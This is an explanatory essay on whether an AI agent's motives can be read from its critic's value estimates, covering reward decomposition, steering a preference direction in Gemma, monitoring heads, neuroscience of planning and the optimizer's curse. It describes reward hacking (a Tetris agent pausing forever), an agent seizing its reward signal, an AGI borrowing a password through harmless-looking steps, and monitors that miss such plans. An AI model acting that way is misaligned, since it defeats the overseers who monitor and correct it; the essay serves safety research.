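Steering had a much stronger effect than in the value-axis study. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the model's activity on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99% of the time, depending on the strength and sign of this change. Random directions of the same strength had no effect.

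Of these results, this one comes closest to reading and changing a preference, although the researchers reported the steering only for Gemma. Steering worked best at layer 23, whereas the probe that read the signal generalised best at layer 32.

The preferences also depended on the character the model was playing. When Gemma played the ordinary assistant, harmless tasks scored higher along this direction than harmful ones. When the researchers told it to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored higher. The scores from the probe on the separate text network did not reverse, so the change apparently reflected more than the wording of the conversation.

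The same direction still affected the choices of all six other characters that Gilg and colleagues tested. But on open-ended questions, raising it made the evil character more evil and did not make the ordinary assistant measurably more so. Developers who tested the direction only in the ordinary assistant could therefore be wrong about what raising it would do when a user asks for a different character.

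## Would a separate critic head for each drive make motives readable?

The critics trained on chess, CoinRun and Crafter each produce a single score, and researchers had to work out afterwards what had gone into it. If an agent's reward is a sum of several parts, engineers could instead give the critic a separate head for each part. A value is an average of future rewards, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the heads add up to the ordinary score:

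V = V₁ + V₂ + … = Σ Vᵢ

Vᵢ is the reward of type i that the agent can expect. Suppose an AGI has one drive to help people and another to win their approval, and is choosing between two plans.

| Plan | Helping head | Approval head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: quietly repair a fault | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| B: write an impressive report | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The totals alone would show only that the two plans score similarly, with B slightly ahead. The separate heads show that A scores well mainly because it helps, and B mainly because it wins approval.

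Byrnes thinks such a breakdown would show which drive a thought serves even if nobody understood the plan. He imagines a way of thinking that is useful for brainstorming, which is useful for proving theorems, which is useful for fixing code, and so on through ten more links to an innate drive. Value would pass back along this chain separately in each head. If the last step gets a reward of 10 for helping and 0 for approval, and the discount factor is 0.9, a thought ten steps earlier scores 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, on the helping head and 0 on the approval head.

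Most of the Thought Assessors in Byrnes's account of the brain do a different job. An assessor for sweetness predicts a taste, not how much the taste will add to valence. A breakdown needs an assessor for each drive's contribution to valence. Under Byrnes's learning rule these contributions still add up, provided that all the heads have the same learning rate and the innate circuits split each override into parts. Adding the separate updates gives

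Σ [guessᵢ + α(targetᵢ − guessᵢ)] = guess + α(target − guess)

which is the update for a single critic.

### Heads for safety, tasks and monitoring

An AGI's programmers could choose its heads, and Byrnes suggests three kinds. Safety heads would estimate whether a plan involves being helpful, deceiving someone, hurting anyone or tampering with the AGI's own learning. They might also estimate whether an ethical person would plausibly do the same, and whether the plan's impact would be small. Task heads would estimate whether the plan leads to what the AGI's owners want, such as a better solar panel. Monitoring heads, including his 30,000 heads for dictionary words, would give people information without affecting the AGI's decisions.

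Byrnes isn't sure all of these heads are necessary. A helpful AGI would work on solar panels anyway if its supervisor wanted them, and helpfulness may make the other safety heads unnecessary too. But separate heads would let people adjust each concern by itself.

Robots have already run with thousands of critic heads. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) extended the value function so that a head can predict any signal, not just reward. For each head, designers specify which signal to add up, which policy to assume, when to stop counting and what final amount to add at that point. For example, a head that adds 1 for every move until a game ends estimates how many moves are left. Engineers can check such a head by comparing its estimates with what happens.

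Sutton and colleagues tested their system on a robot with sensors for light, heat, sound and magnetic fields. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) reports that a mobile robot can accurately learn thousands of these predictions in real time, if they concern the policy it is following.

The heads in *Horde* needed little computation because each was a weighted sum of features that they all shared. A head of this kind that reads 10,000 features needs 10,000 weights, so 30,000 heads would need 300 million, or 1% of a system with 30 billion weights. This matches the overhead Byrnes hopes for. But predicting whether a plan will deceive someone is probably much harder than predicting whether a robot's light sensor will give a high reading. Byrnes thinks the brain's valence assessor uses orders of magnitude more neurons than its salivation assessor and is far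 more accurate as a result. If the safety heads had to be that much larger, they would add far more than 1%.

### Stopping one head from swamping the rest

Separate heads had an early success in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets and fruit while avoiding ghosts. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with a separate head for each object in the game. Starting from the game's usual opening, the agent scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. The researchers used separate heads to speed up learning, not to make the agent's motives readable.

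At first the researchers added up the heads' scores, multiplying a pellet's score by 10 and a ghost's by −1,000. The agent improved until it was scoring about 10,000 points, then got worse. When only a few pellets were left, the ghosts' scores outweighed the pellets'. If a pellet's head gives 0.5 and a distant ghost's head gives 0.01, the pellet adds 5 to the total and the ghost subtracts 10, so the agent stays away. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the total for pellets and other edible things to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghosts' multiplier to −10, so that the same ghost subtracts only 0.1.

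With an AGI, Byrnes worries about the reverse problem, in which an enormous score on one safety head makes up for catastrophic scores on the others. He therefore thinks simply adding up the heads' scores is probably a bad idea, and suggests giving each head diminishing returns, setting a minimum acceptable score, or both. For example, a plan that scores 30 for helpfulness and −20 for honesty has a total of 10, but a minimum of −5 on each safety head would rule it out.

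A minimum score does not solve the problem if the heads predict only averages. A plan certain to cause harm of 4 and a plan with a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 40 both average −4, so both would pass a minimum of −5. The harm head would have to predict the range of possible outcomes to tell the two plans apart.

Byrnes wants people to write the combining formula so that they can understand how a list of scores leads to a decision. The 2025 paper *Compositional Learning for Modular Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Networks* instead describes a neural network that learns to combine the outputs of several smaller critics. People could still read each output, but they would have to analyse the network to find out how much each one mattered.

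Some engineers resolve conflicts between rewards during training. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025), the critic has one head for each part of the reward, and some parts have priority over others. If a change to the robot's policy would improve a low-priority part at the expense of a high-priority one, the method removes the conflicting portion of the change. The trained policy may then not favour the action with the highest total score across the heads, so that total wouldn't fully explain what the robot does.

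### Changing the weights on drives

Separate heads could also let people change an agent's priorities immediately. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) multiplies each part of the reward by a weight and keeps the weights outside the heads:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … = Σ wᵢVᵢ

Changing a weight doesn't change what any head has to predict. If the programmers of the AGI above halve the weight on approval, plan A scores 6.5 and plan B scores 4.5, so the AGI switches to A without any new training. By contrast, when programmers change the reward of an ordinary Atari-playing agent, its behaviour changes only gradually.

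Byrnes compares changing an AGI's desires to steering a car. He expects people will need to be able to change its deepest desires instantly, but he isn't sure how they should use that ability, because it is much harder to see where an AGI is heading than where a car is.

He thinks much of the variation in human personality comes from differences in the weights on innate drives. But he doesn't expect each visible trait to match one drive, since two people can be equally outgoing for different reasons. A breakdown by drive would distinguish two such people even if they behaved alike.

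A drawback of changing the weights instantly is that the heads' scores are still based on how the AGI would behave under the old weights. Suppose one plan leads to a meeting where the AGI could either flatter its supervisor, for 8 points of approval, or give useful advice, for 7 points of helping. With equal weights it would choose flattery, so the heads score the plan at 8 for approval and 0 for helping. A second plan scores 0 for approval and 5 for helping. If the programmers set the weight on approval to 0, the AGI chooses the second plan. But under the new weights it would have given the advice at the meeting, so the first plan was worth 7. The heads would need more training to reflect this, unless the AGI used its world model to imagine the meeting and scored the advice directly.

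### Training every head on the same policy

The heads can be wrong from the start if each one assumes a different future. In the method used by van Seijen and colleagues, each head can learn how much of its own reward the agent would get by pursuing only that reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, a 2019 paper by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, showed how badly this can go wrong. They trained an agent in a small grid containing gold worth 10 and treasure worth 15. Reaching the treasure ended the game, but collecting the gold did not.

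When the agent stood directly below the treasure, it kept moving right into a wall until the game ran out of time. The table shows why, using a discount factor of 0.99 and an invented figure of 9 for the gold, which was some distance away.

| Move | Treasure head | Gold head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, to the treasure | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Right, into the wall | 14.85 | 9 | 23.85 |

The treasure head's estimates were based on the agent taking the treasure on the next move, and the gold head's estimates were based on it going for the gold. After hitting the wall, the agent was in the same place with the same scores, so it repeated the move and got neither. Someone reading the heads would have thought it was on its way to the gold.

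Juozapaitis and colleagues solved this by having every head update its estimate on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total across all the heads. The researchers proved that, if the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action, each head converges on the correct value for the best overall policy.

The heads need to evaluate the policy the agent will follow, not just the same policy as each other. In the final Ms. Pac-Man agent, the heads estimated what would happen if Ms. Pac-Man moved at random. Those estimates add up correctly and were good enough for choosing moves, but they would have been a poor forecast of the agent's future points because it did not move at random.

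### What people learn from a breakdown

If the heads are properly trained, breaking down an agent's value estimates can reveal motives that its behaviour doesn't. Juozapaitis and colleagues also trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. The agents received 100 points for a safe landing and lost 100 for a crash. Smaller rewards, for things like staying upright and approaching the landing pad, helped them learn. The successful agents consistently landed safely, but the heads showed that their decisions depended almost entirely on the smaller rewards. Even near the pad, the risk of crashing hardly affected what they did.

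The heads also exposed an error in agents trained by the faulty method. Some heads predicted large positive values for penalties, which can only be negative. The researchers traced this to small errors that the training software produced early on, which then grew. They doubt anyone would have noticed the problem from the total score.

A long list of scores can be hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues explain why an agent prefers one action to another by finding the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose one action is better than another by 8 for helping, 3 for curiosity and 1 for comfort, but worse by 5 for approval and 1 for effort. The disadvantages add up to 6, so helping alone is enough to explain the choice. Another extension, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025), breaks the scores down by time, which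 would distinguish an AGI that expects approval tomorrow from one that expects it next year.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested whether such breakdowns help people who have never studied AI. They showed 124 participants an agent making 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. The critic had six heads, one each for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. One group saw the heads' scores as bars, another saw maps of which objects affected those scores, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted each decision before seeing any explanation for it, and at the end they described how the agent made its choices.

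People who saw the bars, with or without the maps, described the agent better than those who did not, but only the group that saw both bars and maps did significantly better than the group that saw neither. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected large penalties for attacking its own side, even when it was attacking enemies. The heads had learned these penalties during training, when the agent sometimes attacked friendly forts at random, and their estimates still reflected that exploration after it had stopped.

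The explanations were less useful for predicting what the agent would do. At three of the decisions, participants who saw both bars and maps made the worst predictions, and those who saw neither made the best. Some participants complained of too much information. At another decision, everyone who saw only the bars guessed wrong, apparently because they didn't realise how much the agent's own health mattered. An AGI with thousands of heads would presumably be much harder to follow than this agent, which had six.

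### Do brains keep separate scores?

Brains may already learn separate values for different rewards. *Reward Bases*, the model that learns one value for food and another for water, predicts that individual dopamine neurons should respond more to some types of reward than to others. To test this, its developers reanalysed recordings of 19 neurons from one monkey as it saw cues for different amounts of juice or banana. Some neurons responded most to cues for banana and others to cues for juice, and they also signalled how much the monkey valued the reward overall. The developers call the result preliminary, and they knew of no other published recordings suitable for the test.

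The model can also learn correctly if each neuron carries a mixture of errors for different rewards. A recording from one neuron then wouldn't isolate a drive, and researchers would have to combine many recordings to separate the food errors from the water errors. If the animal's needs never change, the model gives the same total values as an ordinary critic, so researchers could use behaviour to tell the two apart only after a change in hunger or thirst.

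Other experiments show that dopamine carries information about both what a reward is and how much it is worth. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, found that rats' dopamine neurons fired more when a reward contained extra drops and also when only its flavour changed. However, flavour is a property of the reward, not a drive, so this result doesn't show that the rats had a separate value for each drive.

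A rival theory explains the variety among dopamine neurons without assuming separate rewards. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes a version in which different neurons calculate prediction errors from different features of the situation. One neuron might respond mainly to things on the animal's left and another to things on its right, although both help the animal learn about the same reward. This would explain why, in complex tasks, dopamine neurons respond to different features but respond more similarly to the reward itself. If this theory is right, recording the neurons separately would show which features the animal was learning about, not whether it was acting out of hunger or curiosity.

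Both theories may be partly right. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* lists studies in mammals that found dopamine neurons responding to novelty, threat or movement, often with different types of neuron connecting to different parts of the striatum. These findings are closer to Byrnes's picture of many assessors. But they don't show that a brain records how much each drive contributes to a plan's value, which the breakdown would require.

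### What a head's name leaves out

A separate head would show which drive favors a plan, but not what that drive is directed at. A curiosity head would give an AGI's plan the same score of 9 whether the AGI was curious about how a protein folds or about its supervisors' passwords. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends reward decomposition to address a related problem, that separate rewards do not show what in the situation led to the agent's choice. Anderson and colleagues addressed the same gap with maps, which they made by changing one thing at a time, such as removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy, and recording how much each head's score changed. With an AGI, researchers would also have to find the concepts to change.

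The heads also need names. If programmers write the reward as a sum, they can name its parts, or a language model can name them by reading the reward code, as in *TalkToAgent* (2025). But a name may describe what the programmers hoped to reward rather than what they actually reward. If the "helping" signal comes from users pressing a thumbs-up button, the helping head predicts button presses, and plan A's score of 6 would not show that the AGI wants to help anyone.

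Engineers can also let an algorithm find the parts. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an earlier method that looks for parts the agent can obtain without also obtaining the others. *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) learns a set of component values and mixes them differently for each goal. Neither approach names the parts, so people would still have to work out what each one stood for.

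The data may not support a division that makes sense to people. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits a model of people's preferences into a part that everyone shares and a part for each person. The method recovered individual differences that the researchers had planted in artificial data, but on two sets of real preferences, the individual parts did not reliably improve the model's predictions. The method splits rewards by person, not by drive, but checking whether each part improves predictions would also be useful for a critic, since a head can produce a score even if it has learned nothing distinctive.

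Drives that usually go together are especially hard to separate. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) proves that training on each part of a reward separately loses little when the parts vary almost independently, as the accuracy of an answer and its format often do. Helping and approval are probably not independent, because people tend to thank those who help them.

Suppose that every time the AGI helped someone during training, it received 5 for helping and 5 for approval. Each head has its own prediction error, so the heads don't compete for credit as concepts do, and both learn to give 5 to any thought of helping. The AGI then considers helping someone in secret. The correct scores are 5 for helping and 0 for approval, but the approval head may still give 5, because nothing in training required it to learn that approval depends on being noticed. An observer might conclude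 that the AGI expected someone to find out.

Setting the approval head's weight to 0 would show whether the AGI would still choose to help without it. To find out whether the head responds to approval or just to helping, researchers would need cases that separate the two, such as help that nobody notices and praise for something the AGI didn't do.

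## Can a plan's score be read before the agent acts?

People can use a critic's scores to prevent harm only if they read them before the agent acts, whether the critic has one head or thousands. They can do this when the agent imagines a course of action and scores it before starting. How much time they have to read the score, and how much they can learn from it, depends on how the agent makes decisions.

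### From a wish to an action

In Byrnes's account, a decision is a series of thoughts, each with its own score. *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* gives the example of his thinking about having a sandwich for dinner. The thought has positive valence, but it isn't yet something he can do. It may lead to a more concrete thought of walking to a place called Saul's and eating a sandwich there. This thought also scores well because it includes the sandwich, and he can start on it at once by standing up.

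A recorder could read the score when a person wishes for something or when they form a plan to get it. Reading the wish gives an earlier warning, but many wishes never lead to action, and a wish for a sandwich could lead someone to buy one or to steal one. The plan is more specific, but reading it leaves less time to respond, because its positive score may also start the muscles moving. In a person, the gap between the score and the movement might be a fraction of a second. An AGI's programmers could make the software hold each action until a monitor had checked the plan's score, although this would slow the AGI down.

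In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Byrnes compares valence to the signal that steers a bacterium. The bacterium keeps swimming while the signal is positive, and otherwise tumbles and heads in a random new direction. In a person, a positive signal can also apply to plans for later. Someone who likes the idea of finishing a page and then calling the bank has provisionally accepted the call before picking up the phone. An observer could read the plan's score at that point, but the person will score the call again when the time comes and may change their mind.

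### Programs that look ahead

MuZero goes through similar steps in a form that engineers can log. Before each move, it converts the current position into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A learned model predicts the next hidden state and any reward that would follow from a possible move. After several imagined moves, the critic scores the state at the end. Suppose three moves would bring rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the critic scores the final state at 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The score of the whole line is then

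1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 10 = 9.91

The original MuZero ran 800 of these simulations for each move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Engineers could save every line of play and its score before the program moved. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program in the same family, also searches before it acts.

Dreamer agents imagine future steps during training. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, imagines sequences of 15 steps and uses the critic's scores to improve its policy. When it plays, the policy chooses each action directly, without looking ahead. Dreamer 4, from the same year, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft by practising inside a world model trained on recordings of people playing. This practice also trains a policy, so an observer wouldn't necessarily find a plan to read just before an action. Engineers could run the policy inside the world model and have the critic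 score the result, but that would be a forecast of the agent's behaviour, not a plan the agent had considered.

The forecast could also be wrong. MuZero's training requires its hidden states to predict rewards, values and moves, but not to reproduce what is on the screen. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies it hadn't encountered in training. MuZero's search mostly tries moves that its policy suggests, which keeps it closer to familiar situations. But the predicted consequences, and therefore the scores, are least reliable for unusual plans, which are the ones people would most want to check.

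### Rats that pause at a fork

Researchers can detect an option from recordings of an animal's brain while the animal is still considering it. Rats often stop at a fork in a maze and look one way and then the other. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, as rats did this. Many of its neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, so researchers can use the activity of a group of them to estimate which place the brain is representing. At the fork, the represented place swept ahead of the rat, first down one path and then down the other.

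These events are brief. *Observing rat brains as they look to the future* (2007), a blog post about the experiment, describes how neurons for a position ahead of the rat fired over about half a second. In *On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008), activity in a rat sitting at a feeder ran through a whole maze in 220 milliseconds, about 50 times faster than a rat would run it. *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) found that activity could alternate between two upcoming paths at 8 Hz, with about an eighth of a second on each path at a time.

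An observer can detect a path in a rat's hippocampus without knowing whether the rat will take it. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths* reports that the alternation grew stronger as the rats approached the fork, but did not appear to directly control their choices. The hippocampus also replays paths after a rat has received a reward, often the one it has just taken, so an observer who treated every represented path as a plan would sometimes be looking at a memory.

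Other recordings relate more closely to the choice. *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* (Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues, 2022) found that hippocampal activity in the five seconds before a rat entered an arena predicted its destination and route. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Tang and colleagues, 2021), nine rats were trained to alternate between the outer arms of a W-shaped maze. Sequences of activity in the hippocampus represented both options, while sequences in the prefrontal cortex predicted the rat's choice.

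None of this shows how good each option seemed to the rat. Redish's laboratory looked for that in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. Five rats ran through a maze with four forks, with food on only one side after the last fork. About a third of the neurons of the main type responded to the food. On the first ten laps of a session, these neurons also fired more at the last fork, before the rat had reached any food. When a rat paused there for more than 2.5 seconds, the overall pattern of activity became more like the pattern at the feeders. The same happened when rats took a wrong turn, and the resemblance was stronger before they turned back than after. Slow movement alone could not explain these results.

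This is the closest these experiments come to a critic scoring an imagined outcome. But the researchers had recorded the hippocampal sweeps in an earlier experiment, so they could not check whether the reward activity appeared just as a sweep reached the food.

The timing also depends on where researchers record. In *The Road Not Taken*, Steiner and Redish (2012) found that reward-related activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, rose after a rat had turned towards its chosen path. They suggest that this activity reflects what the rat expects once it has decided. Such a reading could come before the rat reaches the food but too late to reveal the decision being made. In monkeys, however, Rich and Wallis (2016) reported that the orbitofrontal cortex alternated between states associated with the values of two options during a single choice. These alternations predicted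 whether the monkey would decide quickly or hesitate.

By laps 61 to 70 in the ventral striatum experiment, the extra activity at the last fork had disappeared, although the neurons still responded to the food as strongly as before. The rats no longer paused at the fork, and they usually chose correctly. Recordings at the fork would therefore have shown little sign of an imagined reward, even though the rats were reliably running to get one. In Byrnes's account, a critic would still score the thought of turning left, just as it scores the walk to the candy shelf, but that thought might no longer include the food.

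### A high score for an unknown plan

Even a score that can be read before the agent acts doesn't identify the plan it belongs to. In Steiner and Redish's experiment, rats could expect different flavours of food at different sites. The researchers could tell from the orbitofrontal activity at the fork that some reward was likely, but not which flavour a rat was expecting.

Place cells have the opposite limitation. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* describes recordings from six rats, covering 25 groups of about 11 place cells each. Activity near the start of the maze predicted, better than chance, which of four routes a rat would take. Two of the routes led to the same goal, but the activity for those two was not detectably similar. An observer could therefore predict a rat's path without learning why the rat was taking it. To find out both what an agent plans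 to do and how good the plan seems to it, researchers would have to decode the plan and read its score at the same moment.

Researchers have already decoded plans in an artificial network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. The agent had no built-in world model or search procedure. The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. The decoded squares formed routes that the agent later followed. The network improved these routes over several rounds of internal computation, and the researchers found they could change the agent's behaviour by editing the activity that represented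 the routes.

Bush and colleagues knew what to look for because every Sokoban plan consists of steps and pushes. But an AGI's plan might depend on concepts it had invented, and nobody would have trained probes for them.

### The same plan, scored twice

A plan's score also depends on how the agent is thinking about it, as in Byrnes's example of going to the gym. Suppose one person's thought of keeping the resolution scores 4, the noise −3 and the membership fee −1. A monitor that averaged these scores would get 0, which suggests indifference, but the person could still set off while thinking mainly about the resolution.

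Further thought can change these snap judgements, so an early reading may be out of date by the time the agent acts. A later reading is more likely to match the decision, but it leaves less time to intervene. Observers could prompt an agent to think about a plan in several ways and record the score each time. They might discover a way of thinking that makes a harmful plan attractive, but they would still need to find out whether the agent was likely to think of it that way unprompted.

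Long plans cause a related problem because an agent rarely imagines the whole plan at once. When Byrnes thinks of walking to Saul's, he probably doesn't think about which road to cross or what to do if the place is closed. The critic scores a rough plan, and he fills in the details later. An AGI might give a high score to the thought of finishing a project on time, and only days later think of borrowing someone's password to do it. A monitor would have detected nothing wrong with the original plan. It would have to read each new thought as it arose and compare it with the earlier ones, in case a series of harmless-looking steps added up to something harmful.

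### Signs that the critic is out of its depth

Some plans go beyond what the critic has learned to judge. Suppose an AGI that values human flourishing considers inventing a way to copy people's minds onto computers. Its concept of flourishing comes from ordinary human lives, so its critic may have no sound basis for scoring a world full of copies. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could monitor the AGI's thoughts and detect such edge cases, even if nobody understood what the thoughts were about. He suggests four signs the program could look for.

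One sign that a plan is unfamiliar is wide uncertainty about its value. A critic can predict a range of values instead of a single number. Two plans might both have an average value of 5, but the critic might predict between 4 and 6 for one and between −20 and 30 for the other. A familiar plan can also have a wide range if its result depends on chance, as with a bet on a coin toss, even when the critic predicts the odds accurately. To distinguish the two cases, engineers could train several critics on the same experience. Their predictions should agree about the odds of the coin toss but may differ about the copied minds.

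Critic heads might also diverge in new ways. If the scores for honesty and helpfulness have nearly always risen and fallen together, a plan that scores 9 for helpfulness and −6 for honesty would be worth investigating.

Another clue is a prediction error that keeps flipping between positive and negative, as might happen when someone feels torn between aspects of a plan. With the gym scores above, switching from the resolution to the noise gives an error of −7, and switching back gives +7. But this flipping also occurs in familiar dilemmas like going to the gym, so a monitor that relied on it alone would raise many false alarms.

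Lastly, the world model might settle into a state that it rates as very improbable, which would suggest confusion. Checking for this could produce false alarms too, because a new invention may look improbable before anyone has built it, and people would want an AGI partly for its inventions.

A critic might be wrong without showing any of these signs. The CoinRun critic that valued the end wall did not respond to the coin, so moving the coin might not have made its estimate any less certain. Extra heads would help only if they had learned different things from the same training levels. Researchers therefore still need to check what the critic values in familiar plans, even if they can detect unfamiliar ones.

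### When in doubt, drop the plan

The simplest response to an edge case is to force the valence negative, so that the AGI drops the plan regardless of its critic's estimate. Byrnes calls an AGI built this way conservative. It might do nothing, because every plan seemed too uncertain or risky. He considers this a fairly safe way to fail, unless the AGI is in charge during an emergency, such as a fire on an aeroplane it is flying. If it were paralysed only some of the time, it could still do valuable work, such as designing safer successors.

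Even a small rate of false alarms could stop most long plans. Suppose a plan requires 300 thoughts, the detector wrongly flags 1% of thoughts at random, and one flag ends the plan. The chance of finishing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it rises to about 74%. An AGI that could replace a flagged thought would finish more often, but the replacement might be the same risky idea in a form that the detector missed.

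Byrnes expects that if an AGI were always paralysed by caution, its programmers would keep reducing its caution until the AGI did something useful. It would then be unclear whether enough caution was left to keep people safe. He would prefer an AGI that could gather information to reduce its uncertainty while staying cautious about whatever remained uncertain.

Programmers could shut the AGI down whenever the detector fired and print out its internal activity and the outputs of its critic heads. They would then work out what it had been thinking about and assign the thought a value themselves. Byrnes finds this unrealistic because interpretability tools probably won't be good enough. People can look at a picture that an image classifier can't classify confidently, but there may be no equally simple way to show them an AGI's thought.

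The AGI might instead want to ask people for clarification, as a person does when trying to help someone. It could use all its intelligence to decide what to ask and how to explain the problem. But the wish to ask is also a learned motive, and it too could fail in unfamiliar cases. For example, the AGI might have to decide what to do if its supervisor was drunk or dead, or whether it was acceptable to ask a leading question. A separate detector is meant to protect people from faulty motives, and it can't do that if it works only when the AGI's motives are right.

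Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that an AGI that wanted to be helpful would also want to correct its own preferences in the direction people would like. Byrnes is uncertain but leans towards pessimism, because the AGI might correct itself towards the wrong target if its idea of what it means for a person to want something drifted.

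### Too many thoughts to grade

People would be far too slow to judge the AGI's plans themselves. In the 2026 revision of his argument, Byrnes supposes that an AGI running at human speed might have 10 thoughts a second, each needing a score and perhaps dozens of other signals. He expects AGIs to run 10 to 100 times faster, and there could soon be millions of them. At the top of that range, one AGI would have 1,000 thoughts a second. If a person took ten seconds to grade each thought, 10,000 people would have to work at once to keep up.

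The reader who objected to Byrnes's chess comparison suggested that people grade only the critic heads' predictions about things they understand, such as the future climate, but conceded that a complete list of what people need and want would be hard, possibly too hard, to write. This would make each thought easier to grade but wouldn't reduce the number of thoughts. Byrnes prefers to use a program as the grader, which is fast enough but still depends on the heads' predictions being right.

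Another AGI could do the grading, but Byrnes doubts that it could interpret the thoughts of an equally capable AGI in real time, even if it ran 1,000 times faster. People would also need some other way to make sure that the grading AGI was safe.

A program could instead check every thought and refer only the doubtful ones to people. If it referred one in a million, an AGI having 1,000 thoughts a second would still produce about 86 cases a day. People might have time to examine that many from a single AGI, if it could wait for their answers and they could work out what each thought meant.

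## Does the reading stay true as the agent learns and searches harder?

For Byrnes, whether to trust a critic head when it predicts that a plan won't break human norms is essentially a question of inner alignment. An AGI is inner-aligned if the value its critic gives a plan matches the reward the plan would actually bring. A norms head is a critic for one signal, so people can rely on it only if it predicts that signal correctly even for plans unlike those it was trained on.

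Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, gives reasons to doubt that the reading would stay true. Many different critics fit any history of rewards, always including one that values only the reward signal itself. They assign different values to plans the agent hasn't tried. A critic can only evaluate a new plan by matching pieces of it to old thoughts. Intelligence consists largely of having new ideas, so as an agent becomes more inventive, its critic's estimates will more often be guesses.

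But Byrnes's claim applies to a head that people use to forecast outcomes, not to one they read for an agent's motives. The CoinRun critic that valued the end wall was badly misaligned with its reward, and that misalignment is why reading it was useful. If a critic guides an agent's choices, its scores can correctly show what the agent is after even when they are wrong about what will follow.

Even a critic that predicted reward perfectly would give an enormous score to a plan to seize control of the reward signal, because that plan would bring the most reward. Byrnes therefore thinks some updates are bad even though they make the critic more accurate.

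### Choosing among 1,000 plans

Searching more plans makes the forecasts worse even if the critic stays the same. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans whose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The critic's score for each plan is its true value plus an independent error with the same spread, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

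The share of a high score that reflects true value is, on average,

(variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors) = 1 / (1 + 1) = ½

The winner is therefore worth only about 2.3. The critic's errors average zero across the 1,000 plans, but picking the plan with the highest score introduces a bias, because that plan is usually one the critic overrates. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

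In this example, a longer search still finds better plans, although their scores are higher than their true values. The result changes if a few plans score highly because of a serious flaw in the critic. The last column of the table shows the case where each plan has a one-in-1,000 chance of scoring 10 when it is really worth −10.

| Plans considered | Winner's score without the flaw | Winner's true value without the flaw | Winner's average true value with the flaw |
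|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −5.5 |

An agent that considers 10 plans comes across the flaw about 1% of the time, while one that considers 1,000 does so 63% of the time. People who tested the critic with a weak planner could easily conclude that it was safe with a strong one.

In one example Byrnes mentions, a search for image-recognition programs produced one that worked out the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive. In another, a Tetris program learned to survive indefinitely by pausing the game. He sees no principled difference between a loophole and a clever solution that nobody had thought of, so he expects a search that can find clever solutions to find loopholes too.

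### Overrated actions and answers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), Hado van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver measured this effect in DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games. The network updated its values using whichever next action had the highest estimate, so it favoured overestimates at every step and built them into what it learned. Its values were often far too high, and in the games Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates shot up. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with another, whose errors were less likely to favour the same action. Across 49 games, the median score rose from about 94% to 115% of a human tester's.

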